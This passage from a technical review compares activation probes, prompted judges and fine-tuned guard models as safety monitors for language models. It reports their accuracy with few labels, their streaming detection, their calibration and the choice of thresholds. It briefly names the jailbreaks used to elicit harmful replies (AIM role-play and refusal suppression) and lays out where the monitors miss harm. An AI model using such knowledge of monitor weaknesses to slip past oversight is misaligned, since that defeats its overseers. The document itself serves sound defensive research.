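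They started with about 8,000 synthetic texts that GPT-4o wrote in four languages and several tones. When they first asked GPT-4o for examples, it leaned on a few telltale words. They therefore had it invent pairs of situations before writing the texts, discarded ambiguous cases, and removed texts that a word-count classifier could label too easily. Then they tested the probes on six outside collections:

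| Collection | Content | Development examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an assistant | 1,028 | 2,984 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations with tool use | 328 | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical transcriptions | 278 | 604 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 274 | 86 |
| Mental Health | Texts about mental health | None | 540 |
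| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, in several languages | None | 1,513 |

Trained only on synthetic data, the attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six test sets. The best prompted judge, also Llama-3.3-70B, scored higher, but the margin is unclear because the paper reports its mean as 0.929 in one comparison and 0.970 in another. The prompted Llama-3.1-8B has means of 0.877 and 0.916 in the same two comparisons. A probe on the 8B model scored 0.887, so whether it beat the prompted 8B model depends on which figure is right.

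McKenzie and colleagues then continued training the probe that had learned from the synthetic texts, using examples from the development sets, half of them high-stakes. They repeated this five times with different random samples. Adding just 32 examples improved the mean AUROC, and with more, up to 256, the probe outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. This comparison covers only the four collections that have development sets, so it excludes Mental Health, on which the original probes did worse than almost every language model.

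Thirty-two examples make up 0.4% of the labels used to train the improved probe. McKenzie and colleagues also trained a probe on the development examples alone. It did far worse when there were few of them, and adding the synthetic texts still helped slightly with 256 examples. Mixing both kinds of data from the start, with each development example repeated five times, gave slightly worse results than training on the synthetic texts first.

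The experiment supports a low-effort way to adapt a probe to a new setting. A developer without a large synthetic set should expect results like those on the lower curve. Such a set is practical to make, though, because GPT-4o wrote and labelled the texts, and generating them took about three hours.

The language models in the comparison did not receive the same 32 examples. McKenzie and colleagues did not fine-tune the language-model baselines on development data, and they leave open whether probes or whole models would benefit more from it. The judges still benefited from development labels, because the researchers used the development sets, which hold 1,908 labelled examples in total, to choose each judge's prompt template. But choosing one of four templates captures far less information about a dataset than fitting thousands of weights to it.

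The probe may also have an advantage because GPT-4o decided what counted as high-stakes in both the training and the test data. A probe trained on those labels can learn GPT-4o's interpretation of a vague concept, including where it differs from other interpretations, while a prompted Llama has to rely on its own. People who checked samples of the labels mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but part of the gain from the added examples may still come from learning how GPT-4o applies the concept to, for instance, medical transcriptions.

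### Why the two comparisons disagree

In Tillman and Mossing's tests, probes beat the judge once they had enough labels. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, 8,000 labels were not enough for a probe to beat the judge until it was also trained on some data from the setting where it would be used. McKenzie and colleagues say the results differ because Tillman and Mossing trained and tested on passages from the same collection and spent less effort on the judge's prompt.

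Both explanations are plausible. If the change of data is responsible, more labels of the same kind will not help much, and developers should label real traffic instead. If the judge's prompt is responsible, a better prompt would move the crossover. The deployment-sample experiment favours the first explanation, since the probe still overtook the judge when the judge was left unchanged.

The studies also disagree about how to pool activations across tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that averaging activations over the passage did much worse than reading the last token. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes consistently did poorly and that probes on averaged activations did well. The models, layers and tasks all differ, so neither result gives a general rule. A developer with 50 labels cannot reliably test the choice and will have to use the method that worked on whichever published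 task looks most similar.

### Giving the judge examples or time to reason

A developer with 32 labelled examples could put them in the judge's prompt instead of training a model on them. Tillman and Mossing tested this with 1 to 32 randomly drawn examples. They repeated the question template for each example, filled in the correct "Yes" or "No", and put the new passage at the end. The examples did not help on any task, and on harassment and violence, accuracy tended to fall as the number of examples rose.

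One possible reason is the length of the prompt. Moderation passages often run to hundreds of tokens. At 300 tokens each, 32 examples put nearly 10,000 tokens before the passage to be classified, and models can get worse at using long inputs. Tillman and Mossing also suggest that the examples may have contained little information about harassment that was new to GPT-4o, or that the model could not extract it. They caution that another dataset or a better prompt might change the result. Random examples are also a weak test of whether examples can help a model apply a policy. A person explaining the policy to a new moderator would pick borderline cases and say why each one does or does not violate it.

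Another way to strengthen a judge without labels is to have it reason before giving a verdict. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by telling models to think in a scratchpad and then classify the conversation. The table shows mean AUROC over the six outside test sets, taken from the comparison that reports the higher figures for prompted judges.

| Judge | Reasoning first | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
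| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.960 | Not tested |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.959 | 0.908 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.958 | Not tested |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.955 | 0.945 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.928 | 0.970 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.901 | 0.916 |

Reasoning helped one model a lot, helped another slightly and hurt two. The smallest models could not follow the instructions, and Llama-3.2-1B gave an unusable response 77% of the time. The two most advanced models did well but still scored below Llama-3.3-70B answering directly. McKenzie and colleagues think this reflects different interpretations of "high-stakes" and the limited work they put into the reasoning prompts. A written policy with definitions and borderline cases would address the first problem. Their prompts did not include one, but asked for a classification in a few sentences and left the model to decide what "high-stakes" meant.

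These judges are therefore weak baselines by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of the few-label experiments here compares a probe with a policy-reading model such as gpt-oss-safeguard. A probe would probably need more labels than these studies suggest to match such a judge given a clearly written policy. This objection applies less to the SimpleQA result, because a better prompt cannot supply facts the model lacks, though reasoning might still help it detect when it is uncertain.

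### Fine-tuning a language model on few labels

The same few labels could also be used to fine-tune a guard model. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B as classifiers on subsets of their synthetic data, trained probes on the same subsets, and tested them all on the outside datasets. The probes were about as sample-efficient as the 1B model and more sample-efficient than the 8B model.

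The probe that averages over all tokens worked best on the smaller subsets. The attention probe, which has more weights to learn, needed more data to outperform it. The last section showed the same pattern, with a simpler classifier doing better only when there were few examples.

The result for the larger model warrants caution because fine-tuned models varied a good deal from one random start to the next, and McKenzie and colleagues did not search their training settings exhaustively. Gemma-3-12B, for example, did much better on one development set after a change to a single setting. A developer with few labels has little data for finding good settings, so this difficulty is a drawback of fine-tuning as well as a flaw in the comparison.

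Other evidence is more favourable to fine-tuning. Sawtell and colleagues cite Mozes and colleagues, who got good classifiers of offensive dialogue and toxic comments from as few as 80 examples by adjusting only a small part of a language model. Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller moderation model matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. That model was trained on a different and larger dataset, so the result is better evidence for using an existing moderation model than for learning from few labels. A developer whose definition of harm is close to the one the model was trained on can use it without any new training data.

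### One to ten harmful examples

Most of these experiments gave the classifier equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. In practice, harmless texts are often plentiful, but there may be only three examples of a new kind of misuse. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, asked whether the extra harmless texts help.

The researchers tested probes on two tasks. The first was detecting spam among the Enron emails, a public archive from the bankrupt energy company, using probes on Google's Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 harmless emails available for training. The second was detecting dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. This task used probes on Llama-3.3-70B and had 340 honest answers. The researchers tried between 1 and 150 positive examples (spam or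 dishonest answers), and compared using all the negatives with using only as many negatives as positives.

The linear probes' errors were weighted by class to keep the many negatives from outweighing the few positives. With 5 spam emails and 1,750 harmless ones, an error on a spam email counts 350 times as much as an error on a harmless one. The probe settings were also fixed in advance, since a developer with three positives has none to spare for choosing settings.

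The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the average result of the five best probes. The text-message rows are for email probes tested on a different kind of spam.

| Test data | Positive training examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
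| MASK honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives helped when positives were very scarce, and the gain in AUROC had almost gone by 50. The difference-of-averages probe suggests why. If single activations vary equally in both classes, the random error in the difference between the two averages has a variance proportional to

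1/(number of positives) + 1/(number of negatives)

With 5 positives and 5 negatives, the sum is 0.4. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, it is just over 0.2, about the same as with 10 of each. Adding unlimited harmless texts can therefore help this probe about as much as doubling both classes. Doubling matters while the learning curve is steep but hardly at all once it has flattened. Other probes also use the negatives to learn how harmless texts vary, so the formula is only a rough guide for them.

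On text messages, the extra negatives lowered recall at both sizes. A probe trained on 1,750 ordinary office emails fits such emails closely, and that fit may be wrong for phone messages. The harmless texts should come from the traffic that the classifier will monitor.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write more spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised AUROC by 0.026 for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance fell when the number of spam examples reached 10 or 20 times the original, especially when GPT-4o-mini had only a few real emails to work from. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, and the probes may have started to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. Synthetic data worked far better for McKenzie and colleagues, who varied the topic, speaker, tone and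 language and did not have to work from a few real examples.

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether probes could find a concept that the model already understood. They used spam, which is easy for a modern language model to recognise, and made the test easier by keeping only the emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked whether each was spam. A judge using the same question would therefore score a perfect AUROC of 1 on the remaining emails. The experiment shows how to get more out of a few positive examples once a developer has decided to train a probe, but a judge would need no positive examples for a harm that the model can already recognise when asked.

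## Accuracy when training data is plentiful

With thousands of labels, fine-tuning a language model becomes practical, and it is a stronger competitor to the probe. Fine-tuning changes the activations a model computes, while a linear probe can only reweight the activations the guarded model already produces.

### The public benchmarks

Researchers who compare classifiers at this scale mostly use the same few public datasets:

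| Benchmark | What the labels describe | Who labelled it | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Prompts, including many jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), and some replies | GPT-4 for training, people for testing | 86,800 training and 1,700 test examples |
| BeaverTails | Question-and-answer pairs, marked safe or unsafe and sorted into 14 kinds of harm | Paid annotators | 364,000 pairs |
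| Aegis 2.0 | Exchanges between people and language models, in 12 hazard categories | People, with a panel of language models for the replies | 26,000 exchanges |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Each reply to a prompt, marked safe or unsafe | People and a language model together | 73,900 training examples |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Prompts and replies in nine languages | Nvidia, which used language models to adapt and translate labelled English data | 387,000 examples |

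Papers that name the same benchmark may use very different amounts of it. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, describe BeaverTails as 364,000 pairs, while Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, trained on 27,186. BeaverTails labels each question and answer together, so a harmful question with a harmless answer counts as safe. Its labels are therefore a poor guide to whether the question was harmful.

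### Probes and text monitors with the same labels

Guan and colleagues ran a comparison on nearly equal terms, using 20,000 labelled replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, half safe and half unsafe. They trained four probes on layer 48 of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The probes used mean, last-token, rolling (16-token window) and attention pooling, and each had about 5,000 to 10,000 weights.

The researchers used the same 20,000 examples to fine-tune a text monitor based on Qwen2.5-7B. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. They also tested Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B without further training.

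The test set contained 346 harmful and 483 safe replies, collected by attacking Qwen2.5-32B with two known jailbreaks. AIM asks the model to play an unscrupulous character, and refusal suppression forbids the usual phrases of a refusal. The table shows the AUROC on complete replies, followed by results from a second test in which the monitors read each reply as it was generated.

| Monitor | AUROC on complete replies | Harmful replies caught in progress | Median position of first alarm | Safe replies that set off an alarm |
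|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15.4% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

On complete replies, both text monitors beat every probe. The fairest comparison is between the mean probe and the fine-tuned monitor, because they learned from the same labels. The probe read the activations of the model that wrote the replies, which is more than four times as large as the monitor. Even so, the probe ranked a harmful reply below a safe one in 1.8% of pairs, compared with 0.5% for the monitor.

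With this many replies, an AUROC of 0.982 has a standard error of about 0.005, so the gap of 0.013 is probably real, but the order of the other three probes could be due to chance. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Guan and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge whether replies were harmful, and it disagreed with a human reviewer on 9 of 624 replies. That error rate is low but not negligible beside such a small gap, and a monitor that reads the same text as DeepSeek may make some of the same mistakes.

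Probes did worse on replies from other models. To get activations for these replies, the researchers ran the finished exchanges through Qwen2.5-32B. On replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rolling probe reached 0.962 and the fine-tuned monitor 0.968, but the mean probe fell to 0.844. Mean pooling was the worst of the four pooling rules on these replies, though it had been the best on Qwen2.5-32B's own.

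On replies from Qwen3-4B, a model that reasons privately before it answers, the best probe reached 0.887 and the fine-tuned monitor 0.955. The probes' input included the private reasoning, while the text monitors received only the prompt and the reply. The reasoning may have lowered the probes' scores, since they were trained on ordinary prompts and replies.

### How early the alarm comes

To stop a harmful reply midway, a monitor must detect it early. Guan and colleagues scored each reply every 32 characters and recorded where the score first crossed an alarm threshold. In a 2,000-character reply, the median alarm positions in the table correspond to about 70 characters for Qwen3Guard, 290 for the rolling probe and 580 for the mean probe. Each median covers only the harmful replies that the monitor caught.

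It is unclear whether early alarms in this test came before the harmful content, because nobody had marked where that content began. The jailbreaks may also have made detection easier, since a reply in the voice of an unscrupulous character could be recognisable from its first words.

The fine-tuned monitor was almost perfect on complete replies, but it missed more than 40% of harmful replies that were still being generated, and it raised the most false alarms. A likely reason is that it was trained only on complete replies, unlike Qwen3Guard-Stream, which learned to score each token.

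The rolling probe had also trained on complete replies, but its pooling rule suits unfinished text. A language model computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so later text cannot change an earlier token's score. The highest 16-token average therefore never falls as the reply grows, whereas a mean over all tokens so far can fall when harmless text follows a harmful passage.

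The rolling probe's best result against Qwen3Guard is its low false-alarm rate, but the counts are small: the probe flagged 3 of 172 safe replies and Qwen3Guard flagged 10. On complete replies, the probes exceeded their target false positive rates by more than the text monitors did.

Guan and colleagues tested whether monitors could predict harmful replies from Qwen3-4B before the reply began, using 1,250 of the model's attempts at answering prompts. Text monitors that saw only the prompt did no better than chance. The rolling probe, which used activations from the model's private reasoning, reached an AUROC of 0.696. Text monitors that could read the reasoning reached 0.672 and 0.649, and they were better than the probes at separating harmful from safe attempts at the same prompt. Most of the rolling probe's advantage over the prompt-only monitors therefore came from access to the reasoning.

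### More elaborate classifiers on activations

Some researchers report that classifiers built on activations beat guard models. These classifiers are usually more complicated than a linear probe, so it helps to know how the added complexity affects accuracy.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, added products of activations to the linear formula. For each power k from 2 to 5, their classifier adds the term

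λ₁(u₁·x)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂·x)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·x)ᵏ

Each u·x is a weighted sum like the one in a linear probe, and training sets both the weights u and the multipliers λ. Raising a sum to a power multiplies features together. For example, (x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², and the middle term is large only when x₁ and x₂ are both large. The classifier can therefore treat a combination of features as harmful even when neither feature is harmful alone.

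They trained both this classifier and linear probes on WildGuardMix's training split, using four language models. On the test set, the linear probes had F1 scores between 0.832 and 0.880, and the extended classifier scored between 0.845 and 0.889. The gain ranged from almost nothing on Qwen3-30B to 0.014 on gpt-oss-20b. This was much smaller than the linear probe's drop on Gemma-3-27B, from 0.978 on prompts held back from the training split to 0.880 on the official test set. The change from GPT-4's labels in the training split to human labels in the test set may explain part of that drop.

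*Beyond Linear Probes* mainly compares different classifiers on activations. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) collects published scores for guard models on the same benchmark. WildGuard, a guard with 7 billion weights, has an F1 of 0.889, level with the best result in *Beyond Linear Probes*. WildGuard's developers also created WildGuardMix and trained the guard on it. Llama Guard 2 and a version of Aegis Guard, which were not trained on it, scored 0.704 and 0.821. On this benchmark, training on WildGuardMix made far more difference than the choice between a guard and a probe.

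Jiao and colleagues built SIREN, a classifier that combines information from every layer. They first fit a linear probe to each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and kept the activations with the largest weights. They then scaled these activations by how well each layer's probe performed and fed them into a small neural network. On Qwen3-4B, SIREN has 14 million trainable weights, which is far more than a linear probe has but far fewer than the 4 billion in a guard model.

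SIREN's average F1 over seven benchmarks was 0.867, compared with 0.834 for Qwen3Guard-4B, which Alibaba built from the same base model. The best single-layer linear probes averaged about 0.79, roughly 0.04 below Qwen3Guard-4B.

The third case uses a small extra layer, found in many recent models, that drafts the next few tokens for the main model to check. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) append one to five learned vectors to the text, run them through this drafting layer and take a weighted sum of the output. Training adjusts only about 20,000 numbers, but the result is not a linear probe on the original activations, because a whole transformer layer comes between those activations and the weighted sum.

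Researchers trained probes on 10,000 prompts from Nemotron Safety Guard and tested them on 500. The best version of one nonlinear probe reached 78.2% accuracy on two Qwen3.5 models. Another nonlinear probe, based on Google DeepMind's design for Gemini, scored highest, at 80.5%. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model given only a question and no labelled examples, scored 78.1%, while Qwen3Guard-8B scored 74.5% and Llama Guard 3 scored 67.3%. With 500 test prompts, the standard error is nearly 2 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank the top three. In this test, 10,000 labels gave the probes no clear lead over GPT-5.4-mini, although one version of the probe also kept its accuracy on a different dataset.

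### Unequal training data

In several of these comparisons, the classifier on activations trained on examples from the benchmark and its rivals did not:

| Comparison | Is the activation classifier linear? | Did it train on the benchmark's own training split? | Did its rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Yes, with four pooling rules | No, the test used new jailbroken replies | No, but one rival had the same training data as the probes |
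| Oldfield and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, the rivals were other probes |
| Jiao and colleagues | No | Yes, on all seven benchmarks | No, they used the guards as released |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes | Other probes did, but the guards and the judge did not |

A classifier trained on a benchmark's own labels learns what that benchmark's labellers count as harmful. A guard model still applies its own developer's definition of harm, and can have a lower F1 simply because the two definitions differ. The same applies to Sawtell and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o.

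Some of SIREN's evidence fits this explanation. The smallest Qwen3Guard caught 95% of harmful examples in PKU-SafeRLHF but only 63% in Aegis, an earlier version of Aegis 2.0. A guard that applied one policy everywhere would show such differences if the benchmarks defined harm differently, although Jiao and colleagues treat them as a sign that the guard's policy is inconsistent. SIREN was trained on labelled examples from all seven benchmarks.

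The advantage over Qwen3Guard-4B was also uneven:

| Benchmark | SIREN's training examples | SIREN's F1 | Qwen3Guard-4B's F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.912 | 0.783 | +0.129 |
| Aegis | 10,798 | 0.829 | 0.782 | +0.047 |
| BeaverTails | 27,186 | 0.843 | 0.801 | +0.042 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 0.932 | 0.892 | +0.040 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 31,452 | 0.834 | 0.825 | +0.009 |
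| ToxicChat | 5,082 | 0.835 | 0.849 | −0.014 |
| WildGuardMix | 86,759 | 0.883 | 0.906 | −0.023 |

Without the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, SIREN's average lead falls by half, from 0.033 to 0.017. The benchmark has only 1,680 texts, and Oldfield and colleagues use it only for testing. SIREN's 1,344 training examples are exactly 80% of that number, which suggests that Jiao and colleagues split the benchmark themselves and trained on most of it.

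Training on the benchmarks cannot fully explain SIREN's advantage, because SIREN also beat the guards on a set of reasoning traces it had not trained on. In a streaming version of that test, it caught more of the unsafe traces than Qwen3Guard-Stream. Unlike Guan and colleagues' test, however, the streaming test measured only how many unsafe traces each classifier caught and did not count false alarms, so a classifier that flagged text more readily would have scored better.

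Meyoyan and Del Corro's results on ToxicChat show how unequal training can reverse a ranking. ToxicChat contains about 10,000 prompts that people sent to a chatbot, labelled for toxicity. They trained three classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, first with ToxicChat's own training split and then with WildGuardMix, and tested both versions on ToxicChat:

| Classifier | F1 after training on ToxicChat | F1 after training on WildGuardMix |
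|---|---|---|
| Pooled activations with a linear classifier | 0.735 | 0.533 |
| Learned weights for tokens and layers | 0.805 | 0.648 |
| Self-attention across tokens and layers | 0.845 | 0.729 |
| WildGuard, the 7-billion-weight guard | Not tested | 0.708 |

The linear probe trained on ToxicChat has an F1 0.027 higher than WildGuard's. When both are trained on WildGuardMix, WildGuard's F1 is 0.175 higher. WildGuard is the same in both comparisons, so the reversal comes from the probe's F1, which falls by 0.202 when the probe is not trained on ToxicChat's labels.

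The second classifier also goes from leading to trailing. The self-attention version has 35 million trainable weights, compared with about 3,000 for the linear one. It stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 0.137 to 0.021. WildGuard's score comes from its developers' paper and may cover a slightly different set of test prompts. That could explain a lead of 0.021 but is unlikely to explain a swing of 0.2.

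A probe can score below a guard model even when it is trained on data from the benchmark used to test it. Khatri and colleagues trained six-layer neural networks on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, using each benchmark's training split, and compared them with published guard scores. On Aegis 2.0, the network's F1 was 0.835 and WildGuard's was 0.819. On BeaverTails, the network scored 0.827, below WildGuard's 0.844 and the 0.899 of BeaverDam, a guard that BeaverTails' creators trained on their own data. The network read only the last token's activation in the final layer. A different layer might have narrowed the gap, since SIREN's single-layer probes did better in the middle layers.

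Unequal training matters less to a developer who has 10,000 labelled prompts from a live service and does not want to fine-tune a second model. That developer must choose between a probe trained on those prompts and a guard model trained by someone else. Zhang and colleagues' comparison fits that choice well if the labelled prompts resemble future traffic.

The developer can also train a classifier on the guard's activations, as Sawtell and colleagues did with a small version of Llama Guard 3. Jiao and colleagues fitted SIREN to Qwen3Guard-4B and raised the average F1 from the guard's own 0.834 to 0.876, slightly above the 0.867 that SIREN reached on the ordinary Qwen3-4B. On Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion weights, SIREN raised the average F1 from 0.770 to 0.871.

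## Calibration and the choice of threshold

A developer has to choose a threshold before a classifier can block anything. Even a high AUROC does not show where to put it, because AUROC measures only how well the classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. Two other properties matter. Probability calibration is how closely scores match real frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the texts that score 0.9 are harmful. Threshold transfer is how closely the error rates in use match the ones the developer aimed for when setting the threshold.

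A classifier can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the table, three invented classifiers score one batch of texts in testing and another in use. Half the texts in each batch are harmful.

| Classifier | Scores in testing (harmful / harmless) | Scores in use (harmful / harmless) | AUROC in use | Are the scores good probabilities in use? | Does the threshold chosen in testing still work? |
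|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.92 | 1 | No, harmless texts get a 92% chance of being harmful | Yes, at 0.94 |
| B | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.5 | Yes, half the texts are harmful | No threshold separates the classes |
| C | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.60 | 1 | No, though they were in testing | No, a threshold of 0.5 now flags every harmless text |

### Measuring probability calibration

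The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its own verdict, so a harm score of 0.03 is a "harmless" verdict with a confidence of 0.97. To compute ECE, a developer groups the verdicts into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and accuracy. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

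ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. An invented set of 100 verdicts gives:

| Confidence bin | Verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 70 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.126 |

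The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.151. Most of it comes from the highest-confidence bin, where the classifier was 98% confident but right only 80% of the time.

A useless classifier can have an ECE of zero, as Classifier B does. ECE also barely distinguishes a wrong verdict at 99.99% confidence from a wrong verdict at 95%. Log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label), does distinguish them. An example adds 0.69 to the sum if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and 9.2 if it gives it 0.0001.

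### How reliable guard models' confidence is

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the ECE of nine guard models on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for replies, at 11.4%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% chance of being safe, but gave a prompt consisting only of the word "unsafe" only an 18.2% chance.

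On jailbroken prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Most of this calibration error must come from underconfident verdicts, which were right more often than their confidence indicated. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. Underconfidence must therefore account for at least 21 of the 35 percentage points. A developer who raised WildGuard's threshold to 0.9 to avoid false alarms could lose many correct detections.

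Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer guards in *Safety Reconstructed*. The table shows five of the 13 they tested. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is another measure of ranking.

| Guard | AUPRC | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.33 |
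| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best of all 13, but Llama Guard 3 has better calibrated scores. Llama Guard 4 has a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard, but its log loss is more than twice the 0.69 it would get by scoring every text 0.5. Some of its errors must therefore be extremely confident.

The calibration averages include a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito", which the AUPRC averages leave out. Without that set, the gap narrows to an ECE of 0.122 for Qwen3Guard and 0.098 for Llama Guard 3. Which model is better calibrated depends on the benchmark. On OpenAI Moderation, Qwen3Guard's ECE is 0.27 and Llama Guard 3's is 0.07, while on BeaverTails they are 0.12 and 0.27. Differences in how the benchmarks define harm could produce this pattern. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard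 in its strict mode, which counts "controversial" texts as unsafe, so its ECE rises when it confidently flags such a text and the benchmark labels it safe.

Unlike the others, Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in a text and estimates how probable those words are if the text is safe and if it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, passed through a sigmoid. Lek and colleagues also had the same model predict a one-word verdict, which lowered its F1 and AUPRC. They give no calibration figures for that version, so LLaDA-Guard's good calibration may come partly from the underlying model or its training data.

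### Prompted judges and probes

There is less evidence on how well calibrated prompted judges are. In their high-stakes comparison, McKenzie and colleagues plotted the scores from judges, fine-tuned models and probes against how often GPT-4o had labelled conversations with those scores high-stakes. Most of the judges and fine-tuned models were poorly calibrated. The probes were also imperfectly calibrated, and usually underestimated the chance that a conversation was labelled high-stakes.

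Letting a model reason before its verdict can make the scores less useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for images and text, one that outputs only a label and one that reasons first. It found that 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were practically 0 or 1, probably because the reasoning has already reached a conclusion, so the model gives nearly all the probability to one verdict. Moving the threshold then changes almost nothing. For example, if 20 of 1,000 harmless texts all score exactly 1, a threshold flags either all 20 or none, and no threshold gives a false positive rate of 1%. When the false positive rate was limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A prompted judge that reasons first may have the same problem.

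In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that probes can be better calibrated than a model's own answers. They asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, whether statements and answers were true, and trained linear probes on its activations for the same task.

| Dataset | Accuracy of GPT-J's answers | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% |
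| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The probes were well calibrated. GPT-J's answers were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two datasets. When a probe and GPT-J disagreed, they were rarely both confident. Much of the probes' advantage therefore came from making uncertain predictions where GPT-J had been confidently wrong.

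The comparison favoured the probes, which were trained on examples from each dataset, while GPT-J was given none. Logistic regression also sets the constant b so that the average score on the training data equals the share of positive labels, which helps a probe's calibration on test data from the same source. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on data from other sources, which may explain why they found worse calibration. Good calibration seems to depend on having labels from the setting where the developer will use the probe.

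A developer can also combine the two methods. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes a linear probe that uses a judge's activations to estimate how likely the judge's verdict is to be correct. The judges there decide which of two answers is better or correct, so the method still needs testing on safety verdicts.

### Recall at 1% false positives

With the threshold set at 1% false positives, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and their best language model caught 55%. Yet the mean AUROCs of the attention probe and the prompted Llama-3.3-70B were close, at 0.916 and 0.929. The prompted Llama-3.1-8B even had a higher recall than the probes at 1% false positives, despite its lower AUROC.

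AUROC can hide such a gap because it is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, and false positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the curve's width. A difference of 12 percentage points in recall throughout that range changes AUROC by 0.12 × 0.01 = 0.0012.

Neither classifier would do well alone if harm were very rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the recalls of 43% and 55% still hold. A million conversations would then include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones.

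| | Best probe | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 43 | 55 |
| False alarms at 1% | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 43 / 10,042 = 0.43% | 55 / 10,054 = 0.55% |
| Alarms per harmful conversation caught | 234 | 183 |

Perfect recall would raise precision only to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while keeping recall at 43% would raise it to 4.1%, so at this base rate reducing false positives improves precision far more than increasing recall.

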